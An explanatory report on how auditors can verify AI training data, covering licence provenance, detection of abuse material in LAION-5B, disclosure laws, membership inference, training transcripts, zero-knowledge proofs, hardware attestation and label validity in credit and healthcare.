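To test whether the records are true, the auditor needs evidence from outside the lender. The broker can confirm the sale, but its assurance that it followed the law is weak evidence, because it would have reason to hide a violation. Some of the people in the records can confirm that they consented. Tracing records this way takes a lot of work, and even a clean sample leaves room for violations. If an auditor traces 3,000 randomly chosen records from a file of 200,000 and finds no problem, the rule of three implies that about 200 unlawful records can't be ruled out.

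An auditor can use fingerprints to determine whether the records match the files, provided somebody took the fingerprints when the data was collected and the auditor gets them from someone other than the lender. Otherwise, a lender that doctored its file could have computed a new fingerprint to match.

Provenance records alone can't show whether the developer used the files they describe for training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that link dataset fingerprints to a particular training run, but a signature proves only who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

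Even if all four premises hold, the law may be unsettled. Developers in the United States often rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide fair use case by case, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites two AI cases from 2025 that had different outcomes. An auditor can establish which permissions the lender holds, but a court may have to decide whether it needed others.

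### How reliable licence labels are

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), a group of lawyers and AI researchers, tested the second premise on a large scale. They traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find and looked for one the creators had attached to the data, since a licence for the accompanying code may not cover the data. They classified each dataset's licence as commercial, non-commercial, academic-only or unspecified, and compared these classifications with the labels on three websites where developers look for data.

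| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The annotators' own search cut the share without a licence to 31 per cent, so most of the missing licences existed somewhere. The figures for over-permissive labels add up only if they include cases where a website lists no licence for restricted data. On GitHub, these omissions make up 374 of the 544 cases. In the other 170, GitHub listed a commercial licence where the annotators found a restriction or no licence at all. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the code's licence for one that covered the data.

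The audit checked which licences dataset creators had declared, but not whether the creators had the right to grant them. Mahari and colleagues note that creators often just download and compile text that other people wrote. An audit can therefore record a dataset's licence correctly even if the person who granted it had no right to do so.

Jewitt and colleagues checked whether datasets come with the licences they are labelled with. The popular MIT, Apache and BSD licences allow almost any use, on condition that copies include the licence text and any copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences, 96.5 per cent lacked the text, and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a notice. Only 28 per cent of the models trained on datasets with both kept the notice. A missing file doesn't prove that the creator objects to the use, and they describe the result as legal uncertainty.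 But a lender that relied on such a label would have little evidence to show its auditor that the use was permitted.

Outsiders often can't check the licence on a model's training data because they can't tell which dataset was used. Jewitt and colleagues began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, kept those that at least one user had liked, and added the older models these were built from. They could link only about a quarter of the resulting 152,246 models to an identifiable training dataset.

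### Searching for known unlawful content

Some material is unlawful regardless of its paperwork, and an auditor can look for it directly. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material.

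Thiel compared the images with child protection organisations' lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. Fingerprints like SHA-256 match only identical files, so Thiel also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints stay similar when somebody resizes an image. Thiel found further candidates by searching for images close to the matches and by using automatic classifiers. Nobody on the team had to view the material. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported the matches to the American clearing house for such cases, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

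Random spot checks would almost certainly have missed all 1,008 cases. Among 5.8 billion links, an inspector would have to look at about 17 million randomly chosen images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Matching works because a computer can compare every item with the list.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a new version after checking the old one against 16.2 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations and against others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which it thought were probably dead by then. LAION calls this an upper bound, but it covers only material that the organisations already knew about, because an image that nobody has reported has no fingerprint on any list. LAION also urged users to delete or clean their copies of the old version, but the new release did not affect models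 that developers had already trained on it.

Matching can also flag harmless material. Amazon (2026) disclosed in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that its scans of training data in 2025 had flagged 1,098,047 items as possible abuse material. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes a statement that Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold. That is a defensible way to clean a dataset, since wrongly discarding a million images does a developer little harm, but an auditor who reported the raw matches as findings would greatly overstate the amount of abuse material.

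### Where the trail ends

Amazon found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its AI training data but often could not identify where it came from. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that the company attributed the material to external sources and could give no further details. In a later letter, Amazon promised more detail in future reports and mentioned web addresses for the confirmed cases, "where available".

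The lender's auditor faces the same difficulty with the broker's 60,000 records. The broker may promise in the contract that everyone consented, but it may have bought the records from other companies, which got them from shopping apps. Tracing the records back each step requires access to another company's files, and the lender can open only its own. Eventually the auditor has to accept a supplier's claim without checking it. A careful auditor would report at which step that happened and how many records depend on the claim.

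Web pages cause a different problem because they change. LAION-5B contains links, so anyone who follows them today may get a different image from the one LAION saw, or none. LAION computed fingerprints of the images in early 2023, which would reveal a substitution but can't bring back the original. Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints and LAION found only 1,714 matches, so at least 1,400 fingerprints matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain the gap, but some files may have changed between its scan and Thiel's. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of each file, along with the terms shown on the page when the file was collected.

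Tracing the origin of synthetic data means examining the model that generated it. That model's developer may restrict how others use its output. OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, accounted for 12.3 per cent of the licences that Mahari and colleagues recorded, and lawyers dispute whether those terms bind someone who got the data second-hand. Even with clear permission, the auditor would still have to find out what the generating model was trained on, which is often impossible. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) has a table of 105 entries, including 43 whose only data code stands for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data.

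### What the disclosure laws yield

California and the European Union now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither law would cover the lender's scoring model. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and the EU rule applies to general-purpose models. If the lender built its system on a chatbot, the published summary would cover the chatbot's original training data but not any data the lender added.

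| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026, for releases since 2022 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Content | 12 topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, their size, any purchase or licence, personal information, collection dates and synthetic data | A six-page template on the model, each type of data source, and the handling of copyright limits and illegal content |
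| Enforcement | No penalties of its own; the state would probably use its unfair competition law | The EU's AI Office, with possible fines |

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, seeing "a distinct possibility" but not a likelihood that xAI would win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the law remains in force (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI observes that general information is harder to protect as a trade secret than specific detail. A vague summary is therefore less open to the trade secret objection, but it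 is also less useful to anyone checking it.

The summaries so far are fairly vague. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's Californian summary covers all its systems together and names broad groups such as public material, data from partners and data from users. In Europe, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement seems to have helped. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. One summary from the small French developer Pleias got an A+ for both, while every OpenAI summary graded so far has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

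An outsider can check whether a summary exists, whether the developer filled in every part, and whether it contradicts the company's other statements. If the summary names a public dataset, an illustrator can search that dataset for their own drawings. Finding a drawing there would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the developer trained on it, because developers filter what they collect. Not finding one would prove even less, since the summary may leave out other sources. Outsiders also can't check the licences, because neither law requires developers to disclose the contracts. The EU template asks for less detail about licensed data than about other sources, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

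Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist. The licence audits suggest this is true of much existing data. The objection is weaker for future data, since developers could keep better records from the start, although they would still have to find out who owns each work.

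Even a complete list of works would be the developer's own account, which an outsider could not test without the data. Thiel could check LAION-5B because LAION had published every link.

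## Proving which data a model was trained on

The lender's second claim, a composition claim, is that the developer trained the model on the 200,000 declared records and no others. A finished model contains no list of its training records, so an auditor has to infer them from the model's behaviour or check how the training was done.

### Three claims

Let x be the record of a customer who told the lender not to use her data, and let D be the declared file. An auditor might have to check any of these claims:

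1. The developer used x.
2. The developer did not use x.
3. The developer used only D.

One good piece of evidence from a model's output can establish that it was trained on a particular document. If a language model receives the opening words of a private letter and continues it word for word for several sentences, its developer almost certainly trained it on the letter or a copy.

Finding no trace of a record in a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because training on a record doesn't always leave a detectable sign. The auditor also has to decide what counts as the record. A developer may delete a newspaper article from its data and still train on a dozen web pages that quote it.

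The third claim is harder still because it covers every record outside D, including those the auditor has never heard of. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes a simple way for a developer to cheat by training first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data. Because the model did train on the trust's data, it would show every sign of having done so. But an auditor who could prove the third claim could then prove the second with little extra work, by searching D for x.

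### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that it could work with black-box access. They tested models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

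The test relies on the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a customer who repaid, the loss is 0.02 if the model gave repayment a 98 per cent chance, and 0.36 if it gave 70 per cent. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so they tend to have lower losses than other records.

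The simplest test, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as an illustration, treats any record with a loss below a set threshold as part of the training data. This test is unreliable for records that are easy to predict. For example, the record of a customer with a high income and no debts will have a low loss whether or not the developer trained on it.

A stronger test corrects for this with comparison models:

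1. The tester trains many models similar to the audited one, some with x in the data and some without.
2. The tester measures the loss on x in every comparison model, which gives one range of losses with x and another without.
3. The tester measures the audited model's loss on x.
4. The score is the likelihood of that loss in the first range divided by its likelihood in the second.
5. If the score exceeds a cut-off, the tester concludes that x was in the training data.

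If the loss on x is typically 0.10 in models that trained on it and 0.30 in models that didn't, an audited model with a loss of 0.11 very probably trained on x. If the typical losses are 0.28 and 0.30, the audited model's loss provides little evidence either way.

Large language models are usually closer to the second case. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained the audited models typically, with one pass over an amount of text proportional to the model's size. The AUROC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. The test became more accurate when training repeated the same text, and a 140-million-weight model's AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten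 passes.

Verdicts on single texts were less reliable than these averages suggest. For many texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to even, and the verdict could change with the random order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data. A random pick of 1,000 would have included about 500, because half of all the texts in the experiment were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues also tried to get the model to reproduce the 713 texts. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

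The test works better on fine-tuned models, which train on less data and often repeat it. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826. On one dataset, the method found 19.8 per cent of the texts used in training while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. If an auditor used it to check 10,000 texts, of which the developer had used 100, it would flag about 20 of the used texts and 99 of the others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The absence of a flag would also be weak evidence, since it would multiply the odds that the developer had used a text by 0.802/0.99, or about 0.81.

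*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that testing a whole collection is easier than testing one item. Suppose a weak test flags 55 per cent of articles that were in the training data and 50 per cent of those that were not. The test is useless for a single article, but out of 1,000 independent articles it would flag about 550 if the developer had used them all and 500 if it had used none. Chance typically moves the count by only about 16. If a newspaper knew that the 50 per cent rate was correct, it could therefore have a strong case that the developer used its archive, but no case about any particular article.

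### Why the false positive rate is out of reach

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider can't know that rate for a commercial model, however good the test becomes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A positive result is convincing only if the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag x if the developer had not used x.
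2. That rate depends on how the developer's model would have behaved if it had trained without x.
3. Measuring it directly means training such models, which an outsider can't do without knowing the rest of the data and the method, and could seldom afford anyway.
4. The substitutes that researchers have proposed don't measure the same thing.

Most of the dispute is about the substitutes. One is texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model can't have trained on. But the model may predict these texts less well just because they mention newer events. Hayes and colleagues say this flaw affects the success rates of around 0.8 reported in some earlier papers.

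A more careful tester compares articles published just before and just after the cut-off date. This removes most of the difference in subject matter, but it works only for texts published shortly before the cut-off, and developers' stated dates can be wrong. If the developer last copied a newspaper's site a year before the cut-off, the test would miss the thousands of older articles it used, because none of the tested articles would be in the training data.

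Another substitute is an unpublished draft of the same work. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, its model would still predict the real text better than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. Publishing a book changes the rest of the training data in a way that an unpublished draft does not.

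Even perfectly matched comparison texts can give the wrong false positive rate for x. Suppose that models trained without x have a 50 per cent chance of a very low loss on x, perhaps through a quirk of training, but always have a high loss on the comparison texts. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for x would be 50 per cent.

The argument is convincing for outsiders but weaker for an auditor inside the company. Zhang and colleagues accept that it is also weaker for researchers who control the training. The lender's auditor could probably retrain a small scoring model hundreds of times without x and count how often its loss on x was as low as the real model's. If it almost never was, the declared data and method would not account for the real model, though the cause might still be a duplicate of x rather than x itself.

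For fine-tuned language models, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the model from before fine-tuning as the comparison. This takes little compute, but it doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues. The comparison shows how fine-tuning changed the model, but the false positive rate depends on how fine-tuning without x would have changed it.

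### A random string as proof

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem by choosing at random what to publish. For example, a newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random and hide it in the code of a web page, where only automated data collectors are likely to read it. After the model is released, someone measures its loss on all 1,000 strings. If the published string has the lowest loss, that is evidence the model was trained on it, because this would happen by chance only one time in 1,000.

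The calculation needs no comparison models. If the developer didn't train on the newspaper's string, the model's ranking doesn't depend on which string the newspaper picked, so that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, if the test accepts any of the top k places out of N, the false positive rate is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues show that this bound holds even for a model that behaves oddly on some strings.

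The result depends on two assumptions, that the string was chosen at random and that publishing it had no effect on anything else in the training data. Harry Potter's name fails the second because, once it was published, other people wrote about him. The auditor should insist that the newspaper deposit the full list of possible strings with a neutral party beforehand. Otherwise the newspaper could invent the 999 alternatives later and pick ones with high losses. And if 1,000 owners each run the test on a developer that used none of their pages, about one of them will get a false positive.

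The test needs losses or probabilities, which many chat services don't reveal. A high rank for the published string is evidence that the model was trained on the article, but an ordinary rank doesn't rule it out, because a developer might filter out strings of gibberish and keep the article around them. The broker that sold the lender 60,000 records could plant an invented customer in the same way, but a small scoring model might not memorise one record enough for the test to work.

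Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark a text by using a secret random key to slightly favour certain words, and a model trained on enough of it will learn the preference. The paper cites work that detected this when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The owner can also show that a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage. A plot summary would not be enough, since the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

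### Training transcripts

None of these tests can show that the developer used only D. To show that, an auditor has to account for every step from the starting weights to the finished model, leaving no point where other data could have been used.

For a small model, the auditor can repeat the training. If the lender hands over its data, code, settings and random seed, and the auditor gets the same weights, then D is enough to produce the model. The lender could still have used other data to choose the settings, perhaps by trying hundreds and keeping the best, but it couldn't have trained the model on that data directly. Many models for credit or hiring are small enough for this, and an auditor should try it first.

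Large models cost too much to train twice, and small differences between hardware runs mean that the final weights wouldn't match exactly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking a training transcript instead, which works like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of every item in D and combines them, along with a number of its own choosing, into a random seed. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.
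2. The developer trains the model and saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed from D and confirms that the starting weights and the data order match it.
5. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the saved weights, allowing for hardware noise.

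The seed prevents a developer from declaring the finished model to be its "random" starting point, or from arranging harmless data in an order that pushes the weights toward whatever values the developer wants. It also makes the order depend on every character in D, so changing even one gives a completely different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints. The developer should also publish a commitment to the checkpoints (a fingerprint that would expose any later change) before it learns which segments the verifier will pick.

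How much re-running a random sample of segments proves depends on how many segments are false. Suppose there are 10,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 300 at random, using about 3 per cent of the original compute. Each false segment has a 97 per cent chance of not being checked, so the chance of missing all k false segments is about 0.97ᵏ.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 re-runs miss them all | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
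|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 22% | about 580 |
| 100 | 5% | about 300 |

A sample of 300 segments will probably catch a developer who cheated on 1 per cent of the training, but will almost certainly miss one who cheated in a single segment. In a training run of a trillion words, one segment holds 100 million words, enough for many books.

Choi and colleagues developed tests that need less computation to decide which segments to re-run. They found that a language model does unusually well on the data it has just trained on, and that the effect fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore use 1 per cent of the data to check that each checkpoint followed from the data listed for it. The tests take about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, not counting any re-runs. In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, the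 tests detected invented checkpoints, transcripts combined from two runs, and claims to have used data that the developer had skipped.

Memory tests can't expose added data, because the verifier doesn't have the extra items to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment, the memory test showed nothing. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, so the verifier knew to re-run it, and the re-run revealed the mismatch. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training.

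Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the checks into the training run. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update, chains the records together so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main test of a 2-billion-weight model, the system made training take at most 19 per cent longer. A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular text, in its exact wording, was in the data.

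The system caught attacks large enough to corrupt a model almost every time, but the simulated attackers spread their data evenly over the run. Replays alone would miss a single false update 99 times out of 100. The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the developer can't forge or copy the program's behaviour, but a determined company would have plenty of time to attack it.

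### Zero-knowledge audits

Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the data, the code and the weights, which many companies would refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that objection, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer writes the training calculation as a very long list of equations, then produces a short certificate to prove that it holds numbers that satisfy all of them. If it doesn't hold such numbers, the certificate has only a negligible chance of passing a mathematical check. Anyone can run the check without seeing the numbers.

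*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents an audit system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its data and final weights, along with proofs that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a question in the form of a program. The developer runs the program on the hidden data and weights, and returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

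For the lender, the program might search the committed records for x. The proofs would then support all three composition claims: that x was in the data, that x was not in the data, and that nothing outside the data was used in training. One example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues is a copyright audit, which checks that every training image differs sufficiently from the copyright owner's images. It cost $108 for about 1,000 images of flowers. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing a title cost as little as $0.42. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs cost $8,456 because it required proving the training twice.

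These were small models, and proving training takes much more computation as models grow. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for so long, involves randomness and builds each step on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with several others, including Kaizen (2024), which proves training step by step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the proof to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model.

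| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Training | 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Training of an adapter only | An adapter for a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | Up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per test, for the largest model |

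At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days. Liu and Sharma cite another system that needs less than a second per step for a model of about the same size, so 10,000 steps would take less than three hours. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that both systems leave out softmax, the calculation that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The adapter method would need about two days for 10,000 steps at its faster rate, but it covers only the fine-tuning. If the lender adapted a chatbot this way, the proof would not cover the data the chatbot's developer had trained it on.

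Liang and colleagues' result for a model with 13 billion weights doesn't show what the training data contained. In their system, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test. The proof doesn't cover the training data, and the researchers warn against reading it as evidence of provenance. They calculated their timings by adding up measurements of the main components rather than by timing one complete proof.

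The lender may be able to prove how its model was trained more easily than the developer of a language model can. The survey describes a method for proving that a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees and work well on tables like the lender's.

A verifier of such a proof still has to trust the cryptography and the software that turned the training into equations. Some versions also need a one-time setup, which is secure as long as at least one participant was honest. More than 75 people or groups had contributed to the setup that ZkAudit could use. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged) but not its weights.

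### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and learn which program ran on which data without seeing the data.

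Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to let a company and an auditor work together without trusting each other. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with fingerprints of the model and the test. The researchers tried this on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts for each of three tests.

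Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI runs on. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it couldn't use one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with secure GPUs could cut this to about five times. Their attestation covers a test of a finished model, so by itself it doesn't provide evidence about how the model was trained.

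Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended attestation to training and fine-tuning, using Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so their system fingerprints each record as the training program reads it. The fingerprints add up to the same total in any order, which allows random shuffling. They report less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations. That figure probably excludes the overhead of secure mode itself, because their stated aim was low overhead compared with the same secure hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the overhead of secure mode as substantial for training on the H100, and notes that earlier GPUs such as the A100 have no secure mode.

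Attestation is therefore much faster than zero-knowledge proof for large models, but it requires more trust. The verifier relies on Intel, Nvidia or Amazon to have built the hardware properly and kept the signing keys safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues' guarantees exclude physical tampering and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. These exclusions are serious when the auditee owns the machine. *OVIG* (2026) calls hardware attestation important but incomplete for similar reasons. Running the same audit on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, though Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one chip could then leak the model or the test.

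*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, when people want evidence they can recheck later without trusting a manufacturer. It recommends sampling for systems that handle a constant stream of work, and secure hardware where everyone already trusts the chip.

### True proofs about false data

Suppose the lender changes 5,000 records from "defaulted" to "repaid" before it computes the first fingerprint, then trains honestly on the altered file. Repeating the training gives the same weights, every segment of the transcript checks out, and the zero-knowledge proofs and attestations are all valid. These checks correctly show that the committed data produced the model, but the data are still false. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data among the things that ZkAudit can't protect against.

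If the broker kept a fingerprint of its 60,000 records, the auditor could use it to detect any change to them. Nobody outside the lender holds a fingerprint of the other 140,000, so the auditor has to check a sample of those against bank statements or with the customers. Zero-knowledge audits make this harder because the auditor never sees the records. A lender that wants the privacy of such a proof would still have to show the auditor at least a random sample of the committed records.

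Forbidden data can also influence a model indirectly. The lender could train a first model on records it had no right to use, have that model generate 200,000 artificial customers, and declare those as D. An auditor could then prove that the lender trained the final model only on D.

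## Whether the training data suit the decision

The lender's third claim is that its records are fit for purpose. Even lawful data that the developer provably used can be a poor guide to current applicants. Fitness also depends on the decision as much as on the records. A file good enough to forecast next year's total losses may be useless for deciding whether to lend to one self-employed applicant. The claim has four parts: the records cover the people affected, the entries are accurate, the label is valid, and the data resemble present conditions.

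To test coverage, the auditor compares the people in the file with the people the system will judge. If a fifth of applicants are self-employed but only 1 per cent of the lender's 200,000 records describe self-employed borrowers, the developer had 2,000 of them to learn from, and perhaps 100 defaults. The file also contains only people the lender approved, a gap that counting past borrowers will not reveal. When the data are photographs, there is no column for age or ethnicity, so the auditor has to estimate these with another model. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes a statistical test that allows for that model's mistakes.

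To test accuracy, the auditor checks a random sample of entries against bank statements or other original documents. The auditor also needs to break down the error rate by group, because a file with 2 per cent of incomes wrong overall might have 1 per cent wrong for employees and 6 per cent for the self-employed.

To test the label, auditors compare it with an independent measure of what the decision is about, again group by group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospitals, has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The lender's label, falling three months behind, is meant to capture inability to repay. If the lender's staff phone late payers after a week in some postcodes and after two months in others, the label partly reflects how soon staff call.

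To check whether the training data resemble present conditions, the auditor compares the training file with recent applications. A rise in incomes will be obvious immediately, but a change in how well income predicts default will show up only after recent borrowers have had time to default.

### When the label is wrong

The label is the hardest of the four to judge, and a case from American healthcare shows why. Hospitals use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a typical one. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider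 those above the 55th.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They knew the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. They could also link each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

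Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients received less care than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and so cost $1,801 a year less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three predictors on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. For each predictor, the table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

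| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Human review had much less effect. Doctors had the final word on many patients, but 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

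Outsiders without these records could not have found the fault. An auditor who submitted invented patients would have learned that race was not an input, and one who compared scores with bills would have concluded that the algorithm treated Black and white patients alike. Someone who noticed that the programme had too few Black patients could only have guessed why. The researchers got their access from the hospital, a customer of the manufacturer, and had no contact with the manufacturer itself until they had finished.

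*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as a label, because cost is well measured and reliable. That is probably true of a check on all patients together. A comparison by race exposed the problem, but the researchers first had to decide that the programme existed to help the sickest patients. The manufacturer had some reason to disagree, because saving money was one of the programme's aims. An auditor can't determine the programme's purpose from the data and needs the hospital to state it. Counting chronic conditions is imperfect too, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the true gap may have been wider.

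### Rotterdam's missing young people

In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the technology magazine WIRED published an examination of an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a score calculated from 315 inputs using 500 decision trees. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year, sometimes with home visits.

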